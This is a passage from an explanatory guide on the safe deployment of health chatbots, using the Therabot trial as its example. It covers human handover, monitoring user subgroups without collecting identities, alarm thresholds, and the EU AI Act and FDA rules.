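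Passing conversations to a person can protect users while the developer works on a better fix. When Therabot detects suicidal thoughts, it shows a button for calling 911 or a crisis line. But a handover can fail at several points. If the assistant detects 90% of emergencies and a nurse answers in time for 80% of those, only 72% of people in an emergency get timely help. The developer should test the whole process, including at night.

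A large service can also have too few staff to hand users over to a person. There were 15 safety interventions among the 106 users in the Therabot trial. At that rate, a service with 100,000 similar users would need about 14,000 interventions over the same period. A general health assistant might need fewer per user, but the developer should estimate the number during the limited release, before promising that a person will be available.

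If a failure could seriously injure someone and no repair passes a fresh test, the developer should withdraw the model. Withdrawal needs a plan too, because people may have come to depend on the model. Heinz told Valley News that some participants formed a bond with Therabot and that he thinks they were disappointed when the trial ended. His team builds a formal handover into the end of each study. A developer can also keep the last version that passed and return to it, provided it doesn't have the same fault.

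### Monitoring groups without knowing who belongs to them

After release, the developer needs results for each group of users, but most developers don't know their users' age, ethnicity or education. Asking everyone creates a new risk, since a leak would reveal both who people are and what they said about their health. Removing names from conversations doesn't remove that risk. Heinz said of the Therabot conversations, "You could look at those data … and likely identify who people are." Only approved researchers can see those conversations, and the team has never used them for training.

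A developer can learn a lot without recording anyone's identity. It can run paired tests on the released model every week, using prepared messages. It can also identify the language of a real message and count the mistakes in it without knowing who wrote it, and both may affect the advice directly. The developer can ask a sample of users to volunteer characteristics such as age and ethnicity, explain why it wants the information, store it apart from their accounts and delete it after the analysis. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the developer should at least compare the two groups' languages, topics and complaint rates.

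The tempting shortcut is to guess. Software can estimate age from writing style, or ethnicity from a name, and the errors usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose the assistant passes 90% of the time for younger users and 70% for older ones, a gap of 20 points. The software guesses correctly for 80% of each group, and its mistakes have nothing to do with how well the assistant performs. Then

observed gap = true gap × (a + b − 1),

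where a is the share of people labelled older who really are older, and b is the share of people labelled younger who really are younger. If half the users are older, a and b are both 0.8, and the observed gap is 20 × 0.6 = 12 points. If only a tenth are older, most of the people labelled older are in fact young. Now a is about 0.31 and b about 0.97, so the observed gap falls to less than 6 points.

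Guessing can also exaggerate a gap. If the software labels people as older because they misspell words, and the assistant fails on misspelt words, the software will put the people the assistant fails in the "older" group, whatever their age. The developer could measure the software's errors on volunteers who have given their real age, but would also have to check whether those errors are linked to the assistant's failures. A wrong guess can itself harm someone if the product starts to treat them according to it.

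Regular checks also need alarm thresholds that allow for chance. Suppose clinicians review 60 emergency conversations a week from each of ten groups and expect the assistant to fail in 5% of them, or three per group. If seven failures in a group trigger an alarm, chance alone will trigger it in about 3% of checks, which makes about 15 false alarms over the year's 520 checks. Raising the threshold to nine reduces this to one or two a year, but if a group's true failure rate doubles to 10%, the alarm will take about seven weeks on average to go off. That is too slow for failures that could kill someone, so clinicians should investigate each of these as soon as they find it and use the weekly rates for less serious faults.

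A change in the model should trigger new tests, even if the developer didn't make the change. Many small companies build on a general model that another company maintains and updates. The law firm Katten, summarising a 2026 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, notes that monitoring may have to cover this underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

### What the law requires in Europe

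Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the system will be used. They must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural and functional setting in which it will be used, as far as the purpose requires. If a high-risk product served older Spanish speakers, an English corpus from five writers would be hard to defend under Article 10. The article sets no minimum sample size or maximum acceptable performance gap, so the developer must choose and justify both.

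These obligations don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The stand-alone category covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Many ordinary chatbots won't be high-risk, but one sold as a medical device might fall under the 2028 date.

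The postponement doesn't cover the transparency obligations, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, so providers of systems that interact directly with people must still make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Orrick notes that the amendments also widen the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias in certain cases. This may make it easier to collect ethnicity or health data for the subgroup checks above, but a developer should get legal advice before relying on it.

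### The position in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device according to its purpose and risk. At an advisory meeting on generative mental-health tools in November 2025, its staff distinguished software that isn't a medical device, low-risk functions for which the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements, and regulated devices that need review before sale. A chatbot that offers general encouragement and one that claims to treat depression could therefore face very different rules, even if they run on the same model. By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for a mental-health condition, according to Mondaq. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

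In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. It outlines an assessment loosely modelled on physician training. The manufacturer would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm in clinical use that it performs as intended. Monitoring after release would depend on the device's risk, based on how independently it acts and how much harm an error could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that devices for patients may need stricter controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake.

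None of this is binding. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and contains 26 questions for public comment. The comment period ended on 19 October. One unresolved problem is how to approve a product that keeps changing. For other AI devices, the FDA can approve a plan that sets out future modifications in advance. In slides, the FDA (2025) asks how specific such a plan could be for a generative mental-health device. Heinz doubts that Therabot will ever be approved, because the agency is used to products that stay the same. As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies.

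States have begun to set their own conditions. Vermont's H.816, signed in June 2026, requires a licensed professional to check AI-written mental-health advice before patients see it, according to Valley News. That is stricter than the supervision in the Therabot trial, where staff corrected inappropriate replies after the chatbot had sent them.
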